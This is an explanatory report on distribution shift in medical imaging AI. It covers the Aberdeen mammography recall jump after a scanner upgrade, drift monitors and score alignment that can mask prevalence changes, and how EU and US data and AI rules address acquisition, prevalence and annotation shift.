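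Some of the differences were choices made by the clinics. Each of the five screening units with Fujifilm machines had its own processing settings, and one unit with a Siemens machine had a set of settings named after the unit. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard dose, and only about a third used the standard dose. The settings also change over time. Among 26 Hologic machines that one hospital physics department tested from 2011 to 2024, between two and six software versions were in use at once.

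A standard that fixed the software version and processing settings would probably have prevented the jump in Aberdeen, because Mia's recall rate rose only when a machine changed versions. But it would not have prevented the original failure, because the machines also had to match the images Kheiron had used to choose its threshold. Even when all five machines matched on the old software, Mia needed a threshold more than twice as high as the preset one.

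The Aberdeen service later tried a temporary version of such a standard, pausing all hardware and software changes to its machines during a 2023 study of a newer version of Mia. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) reported the study, which included 10,889 women, in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Kheiron recommended setting new thresholds before the study began, but time and approval rules made that impractical, so the team used thresholds based on the service's older data. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues thought the increase might be ordinary variation or the result of a software change before the pause.

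The way the clinic used Mia limited the harm from its extra alarms. Two people read each examination as usual, and the clinic used Mia's result only when it flagged a woman they had cleared. Human readers looked again at the images from these 1,345 cases, mostly for less than 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. A poorly set threshold would have taken up the readers' time without sending hundreds of healthy women for further tests.

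A permanent freeze would be harder to defend because manufacturers improve their processing, and Mackenzie and colleagues, who test these machines professionally, think some current settings need improving. Giving AI the unprocessed images instead would remove differences in processing but not in dose or detectors. Hospitals rarely keep unprocessed images for long, which is why companies train their systems on processed ones.

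Uniform processing would also let services pool their cases to set thresholds, which would help small clinics that have too few ill patients for local testing. Kheiron's first new threshold in Aberdeen drew on 200 women with cancer. Screening there found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so a service would have to screen about 25,000 women to find that many, and start again after each upgrade that changed the scores. Even Aberdeen had so few cancers after the upgrade that the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra cases to set the second threshold. If every service ran the same software version on the same model of machine, a national program could set one threshold from everyone's cases and issue it with the upgrade.

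To do that, the program would need to know which version and settings produced each image. The DICOM header usually records them, but Mackenzie and colleagues found that manufacturers store the processing settings in different places, sometimes in private fields with little public documentation. On Hologic machines, a single field can hold up to 145 entries.

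## Whether monitors can still detect a shift in standardized data

The Aberdeen team discovered the effect of the software upgrade by plotting Mia's recalls month by month. Hospitals often have to rely on indirect signs like this because they can't tell right away whether a model was correct. A biopsy confirms breast cancer some time after the mammogram, and a cancer that the model missed may not appear for years. In the meantime, a hospital can run a drift monitor, which is software that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Standardization would hide a shift if it kept this alarm from going off when something important had changed.

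### How a drift monitor works

A monitor compares recent images, such as those from the last 30 days, with a reference set from a period when staff had checked the model's accuracy. For each image, it can use the file header, the features that a neural network computes from the image, or the diagnostic model's score. A two-sample test then estimates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

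For scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates

D = max |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

F(s) is the share of patients who score s or less. If 82% of the reference patients and 88% of the recent patients score 0.5 or less, the gap at 0.5 is six percentage points. D is the largest gap across all scores.

Features consist of hundreds of numbers per image, so monitors often compare them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

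MMD² = S_ref + S_new − 2 · S_cross

S_ref is the average similarity between two reference images, S_new is the average similarity between two recent images, and S_cross is the average similarity between a reference image and a recent one. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is large, the software pools all the images, splits them randomly into two sets and recalculates, typically hundreds of times. It raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a result at least as large as the real one.

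### When the disease becomes rarer

Suppose a model catches 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. A new referral rule then lowers the share of patients who are ill from 10% to 2%. Before the change, out of every 1,000 patients, the model flagged 90 of the 100 who were ill and 90 who were healthy, so 50% of its alarms were right. Afterward, it flags 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 who are healthy, so only about 16% of its alarms are right.

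The hospital has always treated both ill and healthy people, so it still sees the same kinds of images. Only the proportions have changed, by eight patients in every 100, so a monitor that compares image features has little to detect. A monitor that compares scores has a better chance, because the share of patients flagged falls from 18% to 11.6%. Even so, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need roughly 900 patients in each set for a gap of that size to be significant. The AUC would not change, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would miss the problem even if it knew every diagnosis.

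Harmonizing the images could make this failure harder to notice only if it also changed the scores or the mix of features that the monitor uses.

### What monitors detected in chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, Canada. A model scored each image for 14 findings. One monitor used image features, one used the model's 14 scores and one used both. The researchers also tracked the model's AUC.

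When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the AUC barely changed. The combined monitor raised an alarm at the start of the first wave and again at the end, with some delay each time. It compared each period with a recent earlier one rather than a fixed reference set, which may explain why it raised alarms at those two points.

They then created artificial shifts by replacing part of the recent set with one kind of patient. The combined monitor detected a shift when people aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the set, but inpatients or people aged 65 and over had to replace 30% before it detected one. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a monitor is equally sensitive to shifts in every group of patients.

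Detection also depended on the number of images. With 500 images in each set, the monitor never detected an increase in the share of men, even when images of men replaced half the set. With 4,000, it detected the increase once they replaced 40% of the set. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The study is weaker evidence about new equipment, because the researchers kept only images from the ten most common devices.

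In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) combined headers, image features and scores from 90,581 X-ray examinations at Massachusetts General Hospital into a single measure of drift. Unlike the Ontario team, they compared every 30-day period with the same reference set, from late 2019. The measure rose sharply in mid-March 2020 and stayed high until the study ended in mid-2021.

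The model's accuracy became less predictable during the alarm, but it did not always get worse. AUC for an enlarged heart was within its normal range in 71% of the periods without an alarm and only 5% of those with one. AUC for lung opacity also left its normal range, partly because it improved. These figures come from one hospital and one disruption, and the 30-day periods overlap heavily, so they provide few independent tests.

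### Alarms without harm

Supporters of standardization can reply that many alarms are useless and that a hospital would be better off without them. Two studies support them.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that distinguishes tumor from normal tissue. They compared reference images from three hospitals with the same scanner to images from two hospitals that used other scanners. On two measures, images from both new hospitals differed from the reference set about 25 times as much as random samples of that set did. The model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one new hospital and rose slightly at the other, even though the shift at the second hospital was about twice as large on another measure. The model's confidence in its answers tracked the loss of accuracy more closely than the image differences did.

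Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed that a monitor can raise an alarm when a model's answers have not changed. The last step of their chest X-ray networks multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. The researchers changed the features in ways that these weights cancel out, so all 18 output scores stayed the same. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the scores raised none.

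The team also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blurring them and changing their contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the score monitor in 52%. The average change in the model's predicted probabilities was the best indicator of how much less accurate those probabilities became, while a feature measure was the best indicator of the loss of AUC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of failure it most needs to catch before it drops any alarm.

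If harmonization removed differences that the model ignores, it would spare staff some pointless investigations. But this argument does not cover changes in disease rates, which none of the 30 alterations included.

### Forcing the scores back to normal

Some software standardizes a model's scores instead of its images. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) proposed one such method, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. It applies histogram matching to the scores. For each scanner, the software finds the conversion that gives a set of recent scores the same distribution as the reference set, then applies that conversion to every later score from that scanner.

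The method needs no diagnoses, and 250 mammography examinations were enough to fit it. It was tested on a breast cancer model and three makes of scanner that the model had not been trained on. On one manufacturer's machines in Hungary, Youden's index (the share of ill patients caught plus the share of healthy patients cleared, minus 1) rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two makes the index hardly changed, but the method restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The AUC stays the same because the method does not change the order of the scores.

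The method also quickly returned the model to its intended balance after a simulated software update that sharpened the images, so it is a plausible remedy for failures like Mia's.

Alignment assumes that the disease is about as common among the new patients as it was in the reference set. In the earlier example, the model flagged 18% of patients when 10% were ill and 11.6% when 2% were ill. Alignment would raise the scores, as if a scanner fault had caused the drop, until the model flagged 18% again, or 180 of every 1,000 patients. Only 20 of those 1,000 are ill, so at most 11% of the alarms could be correct, compared with 16% without alignment. If the disease became more common instead, alignment would lower the scores, and the model would stop flagging some patients, including some who are ill.

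A monitor that received only the aligned scores would find 18% of patients flagged, as before, and raise no alert. As critics fear, the correction creates new errors and removes the sign that would have revealed them.

Roschewitz and colleagues warn against using the method automatically when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days before applying a correction so that staff can look for other causes. If a hospital knows the new disease rate, it can adjust the reference set to match. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that the correction should change nothing when there is no shift. A large correction can therefore warn staff of a shift if the software records it, but it does not show whether the scanner or the patients changed.

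Outside medicine, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of models that adjust themselves. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, they argue that such adjustment only postpones failure, and they pair it with a separate monitor that estimates the model's errors and signals when to retrain it.

### Telling a new scanner from new patients

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz and three colleagues later tried to identify the cause of a shift without using any diagnoses. They tested their method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

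Monitors based on scores and features turned out to have opposite weaknesses. With 250 mammography examinations, the score monitor detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while most feature monitors detected at least 80%. For changes in how common the condition was, score monitors did much better, and feature monitors detected fewer than half the cases on average. The researchers therefore combined the two:

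1. The software compares both scores and features with the reference set.
2. If either differs, it estimates the new disease rate from the scores.
3. It resamples the reference set to have that disease rate and compares the features again. If they now match, the shift was in prevalence.
4. If they still differ, the images have changed in some other way. The software then compares the scores again. If resampling has removed a difference in scores, both kinds of shift are present.

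With 1,000 images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts. With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, it identified 89% of scanner changes. When prevalence and scanner changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images. However, it cannot tell a new scanner from a new mix of men and women, because both change the images. The researchers suggest adding information about patients and equipment to tell them apart.

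Standardization could make this task easier by ruling out some scanner changes, provided that the harmonization software leaves differences between patients alone.

### Monitors before and after harmonization

No published study appears to have run the same drift monitor on images before and after harmonization and compared the alarms, so there seems to be no direct evidence on whether harmonization hides a shift from monitors.

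The usual test of harmonization gives critics some support. Yang and colleagues describe how researchers check the result by running statistical tests or training a classifier to look for remaining differences between sites. Many drift monitors use the same techniques, so a harmonization method that passes has, by definition, left that kind of monitor unable to detect those differences. Researchers also cannot tell from the test whether the differences that harmonization removed came from scanners or patients.

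A monitor that raises no alarm may also have missed differences that remain in the data. Islam and colleagues trained probes to identify the scanning site from raw brain scans. These probes did poorly on harmonized scans, although new probes could still identify the site. A monitor that computes features with a fixed network could miss differences in the same way.

The closest evidence on how standardization affects a monitor's measurements comes from pathology. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the features of two collections of breast tissue images, one from their own archive and one from TCGA. Macenko and Reinhard normalization barely changed the distance and sometimes increased it. The collections differed in their tissue and in the types of stain used, which color correction cannot change. This suggests that normalization would not hide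 a large change in what the slides contain, but a modest fall in disease rates would be much subtler.

The network that computes the features can also hide a shift. Bhat and colleagues divided each distance by the distance between two halves of one collection. Three networks gave ratios of 16 to 17, while three large pathology models trained on huge collections gave 7 to 8. Features that vary less between hospitals are useful for diagnosis but make a monitor less sensitive. A hospital may therefore need separate networks for diagnosis and monitoring.

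How often the software updates its correction may matter most. In the earlier example, a measurement is 100 in healthy people and 110 in ill people, and hospital A's scanner adds 5. If the share of ill people at A falls from 80% to 20%, the average measurement falls from 113 to 107. If the software always subtracts 5, the average still falls, from 108 to 102, and a monitor can detect the drop. Software that recalculates its correction every month to keep the average at 108 removes the drop. Matching the whole distribution, as score alignment does, would also remove any difference in its shape.

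Physical calibration and corrections based on traveling subjects are therefore much safer for monitoring than software that keeps refitting itself to recent patients.

### File headers and original images

Exchange standards make it possible to trace a shift that harmonization might hide. If every file records the scanner's maker, model and software version in the same place, a monitor can track each machine separately. A change in patients would usually affect several machines, while a fault or upgrade would affect one machine or one software version, as the headers showed in Aberdeen.

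Merkow and colleagues used headers to help explain a loss of accuracy at Massachusetts General. Before the pandemic, fewer than 20% of the X-rays were front-to-back views, in which the heart looks larger than it is. By mid-2020 the share was over 40%, and the model's AUC for detecting an enlarged heart fell over the same period. The timing gave staff something specific to investigate, though it does not prove that the change of view caused the fall. A monitor that compared only image features would have shown that the images had changed, but not why.

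Patient records can be just as useful for detecting a shift. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in young children that did much worse on new patients than in development. The new images still looked different after the team cropped and normalized them the same way as the old ones. The new patients were also younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney improved its AUC only slightly, so these differences explained little of the drop.

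Headers can reveal only changes in what they record. They usually contain no diagnosis, so they cannot show that a disease has become rarer. Harmonization software can also leave the data's history incomplete if it writes a new file without copying the original header or adding its own version number.

A hospital that kept the original image alongside the harmonized one would preserve evidence that headers lack, and could run a monitor on each version. The table shows the pattern to expect if the harmonization software applies a fixed correction.

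| What changed | Monitor on original images | Monitor on harmonized images | Monitor on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner, fully corrected | Alarm | Silent | Silent |
| New scanner, poorly corrected | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm if the change affects the model |
| Update to the harmonization software | Silent | Alarm | Alarm if the change affects the model |
| Disease becomes rarer | Usually silent | Usually silent | Alarm, given enough patients |

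This plan can fail if data are deleted too soon. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform with two commercial chest X-ray products at two groups of British public hospitals. The platform kept the data behind its image and score checks for only 30 days. The researchers extracted one group's data too late to reanalyze them, so they could report these checks only for the other group. A hospital that cannot store every original could keep a random monthly sample from each machine. In the tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, 500 images were usually enough to identify the cause of a shift.

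## What legal data standards require and which shifts they reach

A hospital can trace a shift to a scanner upgrade, or compare its patients with a model's training patients, only if someone kept the necessary records. European and American laws require some of these records but regulate the scanners much less. Most of the mandates are standards for exchanging data, which leave hospitals free to decide how to make an image.

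### Europe's exchange format

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, the broadest mandate of this kind. The regulation gives patients the right to see their electronic records and send them to any healthcare provider in the EU. It also opens health data to researchers who obtain a permit.

Both purposes depend on data that different systems can read, so the regulation requires a common file format, the European electronic health record exchange format. It will consist of fixed data fields, shared codes for their values, and technical specifications for sending the files. The format must cover six categories of data: medical images and their reports, patient summaries, prescriptions, dispensations (records that a pharmacy has supplied a medicine), test results and discharge reports.

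Article 2 defines interoperability as the exchange of information "without changing the content of the data". Harmonization deliberately changes the content, so software that redrew hospital A's X-rays in hospital B's style before sending them would not meet this definition. The images should arrive as hospital A stored them, including their site signature. A researcher can still harmonize them afterward, but the definition favors sending unaltered originals, which a drift monitor can use.

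The regulation's description of medical images does not include scanner settings, dose or processing software. Its technical requirements for record software cover data sharing, security and access logs, and they also apply to AI systems whose makers claim compatibility with that software. A company could meet all of these requirements with a model that fails at many of the hospitals it can exchange data with.

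According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), hospitals can also keep their own internal formats as long as they can import and export data in the common one. Patients' rights extend to older records that are already digital, so archived images, with traces of the machines that made them, will circulate alongside new ones.

The regulation takes effect in stages:

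| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to set the exchange format's specifications, quality rules for records and the design of a label for datasets |
| March 26, 2029 | Providers start exchanging patient summaries, prescriptions and dispensations, and researchers can apply for most kinds of data |
| March 26, 2031 | Providers start exchanging images, test results and discharge reports, and researchers can apply for genetic data, clinical trial data and a few other kinds |

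Researchers have to wait until 2031 for some kinds of data, but not for images. Developers may therefore be able to train models on pooled European images two years before hospitals have to exchange images in the common format.

The EU's specifications for images were still unsettled in 2026. A Commission regulation of September 18 on the EU's cross-border health network (reproduced on the Norwegian legal site Europalov as *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2083 av 18. september 2026 om MyHealth@EU*, 2026) referred to the format's legal act as "to be adopted". Two standards bodies have drafted a proposal, which van den Heuvel and Kammerer presented to software developers in March (*EU Imaging Report*, 2026). It consists of a report on the examination and a manifest of links to the images in the hospital's archive. The consultancy Ringholm expects the same two documents and lists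 the manifest's file type as undecided. Under this design, the common format would give doctors a link to the image and a colleague's interpretation of it, without changing the image itself.

The Standing Committee of European Doctors, CPME (2025), asked for the format to include all relevant annotations, such as measurements, markers and outlines, and to keep them linked to the image. Researchers could then compare how radiologists at two hospitals outline the same kind of tumor, which is one way to detect annotation shift. The change could also remove a shortcut. A network can use a ruler or arrow drawn into the pixels as a sign that a doctor was already suspicious, but developers could easily leave out a mark stored in a separate field.

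### Europe's rules on datasets and AI

The dataset label is more relevant to distribution shift. Hospitals and researchers must label datasets they built with public money when they share them for research, and the label is optional for other datasets. It covers documentation, technical quality (such as completeness and accuracy), coverage (including how well the people in the dataset represent the population), and any examination for bias. The authority that handles research permits can revoke the label if a dataset does not meet the requirements.

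A good dataset label might not expose a shortcut. If hospitals A and B from the first example pooled their X-rays, every file could be complete and every diagnosis accurate, and a model could still score well by recognizing the hospital. The dataset label would reveal this risk only if it gave the disease rate at each site. The regulation's list of elements does not explicitly include those rates, though a thorough bias examination might.

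The list also has an item on changes to the data, but it mentions only merging datasets, adding data and linking to other datasets. A developer who receives harmonized images may therefore not learn from the label that they were harmonized. The Commission can add elements to the list, and it still has to decide what information the public catalog of datasets must contain. It could use either power to require disease rates, scanner models and processing history for each site.

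The Commission has another power that could address annotation shift. By the same 2027 deadline, it must set quality rules for the data that providers enter in patient records, covering meaning, uniformity, consistency, accuracy and completeness. Rules on meaning could define when a doctor should record "pneumonia" and when "suspected pneumonia". Each entry must already show which provider and professional made it and when, and the European Union lets member states require more, such as the scanner's software version.

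The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates developers directly and treats most AI that reads medical images as high-risk. Article 10 requires training and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Neither article sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum loss of AUC at a new hospital.

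These two articles can reach all three kinds of shift because they concern how the model fits its setting as well as the format of its data. A developer that trained a model at specialist hospitals and sold it to community clinics would have to explain why the training data suited those clinics. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies the articles to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. The Commission must take Article 10 into account when it designs the dataset label, so developers may come to use the label as evidence that their data are representative, which makes the absence of site-by-site disease rates more serious.

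### American rules on images and AI disclosures

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for patient records. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's data exchange programs.

In 2024, ONC proposed requiring this software to support links to diagnostic images, as part of a package called HTI-2. It withdrew the proposal in December 2025, along with the other unfinalized parts of HTI-2. Weeks later it started over with a *Request for Information*, asking whether technical standards and certification criteria would improve how patients and doctors access, exchange and use images. It took comments until March 16, 2026. The request concerned how images move between hospitals, not how hospitals make them, so any resulting rule,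 like the European format, would probably not affect acquisition shift.

For a time, American rules required disclosures that could reveal a shift. From January 2025, certified software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in a list often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's developer and funding, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data. The rule covered tools supplied with record software, so it probably reached few systems that read scans. The same disclosures would be useful for those systems too.

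In December 2025, ONC proposed HTI-5, a deregulatory rule that would have removed 34 of its certification program's 60 criteria, along with the model cards, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. The final rule, released on October 26, 2026, cut only 14 criteria and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still drops the model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, identifies three requirements the rule removes: showing users the facts about a tool, keeping those facts up to date, and managing the tool's risks, which included monitoring it for drift. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability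 Office.

ONC gave three reasons for the change, as summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on healthcare AI. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of commenters opposed the change. Some of them argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software.

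Low use at the bedside is a reason to stop displaying the information there, but a hospital's purchasing committee may still need it. Suppose the committee at hospital B, where 4% of patients are ill, learns that a developer tested its model at a hospital where 40% were. It can work out before buying that most of the alarms will be false. Otherwise, the hospital would find this out only by using the model on its own patients. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts in their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can insist on this, but a small clinic may not have the bargaining power.

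HTI-5 also encourages data exchange. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC calls the move to FHIR a "strategic imperative" and plans to build future requirements on it. American certification is therefore moving toward standards for data exchange and away from disclosures about the models that use the data, while the EU is adding both a format and a label.

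### Laws that regulate the machines

Some laws do set acquisition standards. The best-known American example, the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992, requires facilities to have a certificate and undergo yearly inspections. Staff must regularly X-ray a phantom to check image quality, and the average dose to a standard breast may not exceed 3 milligray per image.

These are minimum requirements, and they allow much variety. For digital machines, FDA regulations require each facility to follow essentially the quality program that the machine's manufacturer recommends. Two clinics with machines from different manufacturers can therefore follow different programs, both obey the law, and produce images that look different to an AI system. The American study that linked X-ray exposure to AI false alarms is consistent with this, since all its facilities operated under the same federal law.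 The UK's screening standards likewise did not prevent the jump in recalls in Aberdeen.

The American law's rules on follow-up, reporting and record keeping may help AI more than its rules on scanners. Each facility must follow up its positive mammograms and compare them with biopsy results, which gives it some of the confirmed diagnoses it needs to set or check a model's threshold. A facility that follows up only positive mammograms learns little about the cancers its readers missed, though. Radiologists must end each report with one of a fixed set of assessments, such as "negative" or "suspicious", so labels from different clinics use the same terms. Facilities must also keep mammograms for at least five years, so a hospital could rerun a model on old images after something went wrong.

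A stricter acquisition law could require every machine to produce equivalent images, for example by mandating specific processing software or requiring calibration against a common reference. The evidence for such a law is mixed. In the prostate cancer study, physical calibration restored a model's performance at an outside hospital, but in Sweden and Switzerland, different AI products reacted differently to the same manufacturer's mammograms. Legislators would have to pick a reference that suited both current and future products.

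### Which standards reach which shifts

The table shows how each kind of standard affects each kind of shift. "Reduces" means the standard makes the difference between hospitals smaller, and "reveals" means it makes the difference easier to find. The entries are judgments based on how each standard works and on the studies described in earlier sections.

| Kind of standard | Acquisition shift | Prevalence shift | Annotation shift |
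|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Mostly leaves alone; can fix errors in how software displays a file | Leaves alone | Leaves alone, unless the format carries annotations, which reveals it |
| Vocabulary | Leaves alone | Reveals, if hospitals apply the codes in the same way | Reduces in part |
| Acquisition rules | Reduces for new images | Leaves alone | Mostly leaves alone |
| Calibration against a reference object | Reduces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
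| Provenance metadata (records of where data came from and how they were made) | Reveals | Reveals only if it records who was examined and why | Reveals if it records who labeled the case and by what method |

No standard in the table reduces prevalence shift. A data standard can at most help staff see a difference in prevalence and adjust to it. The standards that reduce a shift mostly reduce acquisition shift, which current mandates regulate least.

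A shared vocabulary can also mislead. Suppose hospitals C and D have identical patients, of whom 10% have confirmed pneumonia and another 10% might have it. Doctors at C enter the pneumonia code for both groups, and doctors at D enter it only for confirmed cases. A researcher who compared the codes would find rates of 20% and 10% and conclude that C's patients were sicker, but the difference is an annotation shift. If the researcher then adjusted a model for the higher disease rate at C, the model would raise more alarms there than the patients' condition justified. To prevent this, the hospitals would need to share a definition of the code as well as the code itself.

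Two standards together can also do what neither does alone. If a model's scores drop at one clinic, metadata can show that no machine was upgraded, and consistently used codes can show that fewer patients had the disease. Exchange standards can therefore be valuable even though most of their entries in the table are "leaves alone" or "reveals".

### Hospitals that share a record format

Prediction models that use patient records offer a more direct test, because some hospitals have already converted their records to a common structure. One widely used structure, OMOP, stores diagnoses, medicines and test results in the same tables with the same codes, so one program can run on the records of every hospital that uses it.

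In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model for electronic health records*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) took a model that Stanford had trained on the records of 2.57 million patients and tested it on eight prediction tasks, using data from a children's hospital in Toronto and a public collection of hospital records from Boston. With local adaptation, it matched conventional models trained on all the local data, and it did 13% better when few labeled patients were available. After the researchers also continued its training on local records, it needed fewer than 1% of the labeled examples to match the conventional models.

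These results support standardization as a way to make models easier to move between hospitals. They do not show that a model works at a new hospital without adaptation, since the researchers adapted it with data from local patients each time. The study also had no comparison in which hospitals kept their own formats, so it cannot show how much of the success came from the shared format.

Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018) had used FHIR in a similar way in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*. They converted the records of two American hospitals to FHIR and predicted in-hospital deaths with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94. They trained a separate model for each hospital, so only the method of building the model carried over.

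Moving a model to a new hospital without adapting it is a harder test. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning Prediction Models in the ICU* (2024), Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues converted records of more than 300,000 stays in American and European intensive care units to the same variables and units, then trained models to predict death, kidney injury and sepsis. The AUC still fell by as much as 0.2 at new hospitals. Training on data from several hospitals reduced the drop, but training methods designed to improve generalization did not noticeably help. The shared format gave the models' inputs the consistency that OMOP and FHIR are meant to provide, though it was neither of those formats.

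Such losses occur partly because hospitals differ in which tests they order. Suppose 10% of patients have sepsis at both of two hospitals. Hospital E measures lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, in everyone. At hospital F, doctors order the test for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the rest. Of every 1,000 patients at F, 80 with sepsis and 90 without it have a lactate result, so 47% of patients with a result have sepsis, compared with 10% of all patients. A model trained at F could learn to use the presence of a result as a shortcut. It would then overestimate the risk for most patients at E, where everyone has a result, even though both hospitals use the same code, unit and column name for lactate.

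Differences in when doctors order tests are the equivalent of acquisition shift for patient records, and a data model does not remove them. A law could remove them only by specifying when doctors must order a test.

### The case for mandates

Mandates make it practical to pool data from many hospitals. Fourteen clinics the size of the one in the earlier example would have enough X-rays between them for a precise local test. Voluntary standards may not produce this pooling, because a clinic gains little by adopting a format its neighbors ignore, while a law can make them all switch together.

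Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates can create a shortcut, as Compton and colleagues found with chest X-rays. Developers can correct this more easily when the data identify each patient's hospital and diagnosis consistently, because they need to know the rates before rebalancing them. Pooling therefore works best if the shared files keep the hospital's identity. If a privacy rule removed it, the network could still recognize the hospital from the pixels, but the developer would not know which hospital each image came from.

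A second benefit is faster external validation. In *Feasibility and evaluation of a large-scale external validation approach for patient-level prediction in an international data network*, Reps, Williams and colleagues (2020) used the OMOP format to rebuild five published models that predict strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and tested them on nine databases in three countries within 60 days. On the databases that had enough data, the models' average AUCs in women were only 0.57 to 0.63. The common format did not improve the models, but it helped the researchers find their weakness quickly. This is a strong argument for mandates, because most medical AI is never tested at that many sites.

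Testing models on images is harder than testing them on records. A test needs a confirmed diagnosis for every patient, and the European format will include a radiologist's report, which may be wrong. European researchers will also have to work inside secure computing environments and can take out only data that cannot identify anyone. Companies would have to bring their models into these environments to test commercial products, and some may refuse for fear of revealing them.

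Supporters also point to traceability, which made it possible to explain the extra recalls in Aberdeen. None of the European or American rules described above yet requires manufacturers to record their processing settings in the same, documented place. Meeting such a requirement would take little effort, since manufacturers already write most of the information somewhere in the file.

### The case against mandates

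Critics worry most that a hospital will see that a record system complies with the European rules, or that a dataset has a quality label, and assume that an AI model trained on the data will work on its patients. As the table shows, a hospital could meet every file-format requirement without reducing any of the three shifts. But nobody has measured whether certificates make hospitals test less. The concern is also partly about the label's wording. A label that listed each hospital's disease rate and scanners would encourage buyers to compare them with their own, while a single "quality" grade might discourage this. The EU has not yet settled the label's design.

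A legal standard can also delay improvements in technology. If a law fixed the processing software on every mammography machine, manufacturers would need approval before improving it, and patients might miss out on the benefit in the meantime. ONC's head, Tom Keane, made a similar point about certification when HTI-5 came out, saying it should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling", Nonalgorithmic reported.

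This objection is much weaker against exchange standards, which do not restrict how anyone builds a scanner. The EU's regulation also requires the Commission to update the format as medical codes change. For scanners, legislators could let machines differ but require manufacturers to announce any change that might affect the images and to supply sample images made before and after it. The AI company would have to reset its threshold before hospitals installed the upgrade. This would have addressed the cause of the jump in Aberdeen while allowing the upgrade. It would take manufacturers time, and AI companies would need enough local cancer cases to set each new threshold, which Aberdeen had trouble finding.

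The objection about poorer hospitals is the hardest to answer. If a law required particular machines, a clinic that could not afford them would have to stop scanning or operate illegally. Its patients would lose scans that were good enough for a human reader so that AI could be more reliable elsewhere. An exchange standard costs less, but it can exclude people from the data. The European Commission notes that the regulation does not oblige anyone to digitize paper records. Hospitals that still depend on paper will contribute less data, so developers will train and test models mostly on patients from better-equipped hospitals. A model could then meet every legal standard but perform worst in hospitals whose staff have the least capacity to notice its errors.

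Long transition periods and the freedom to keep internal formats make compliance easier, but they do not cover the cost of new software. Public funding would help more, and simple forms of calibration, such as the reference slide for tissue scanners, might too. Regulators could also require developers to test on data from poorly equipped clinics before selling to them, a requirement that Article 10 of the AI Act arguably already implies. Without some measure of this kind, a mandate would make data from the richest hospitals more alike but leave the largest differences in place.
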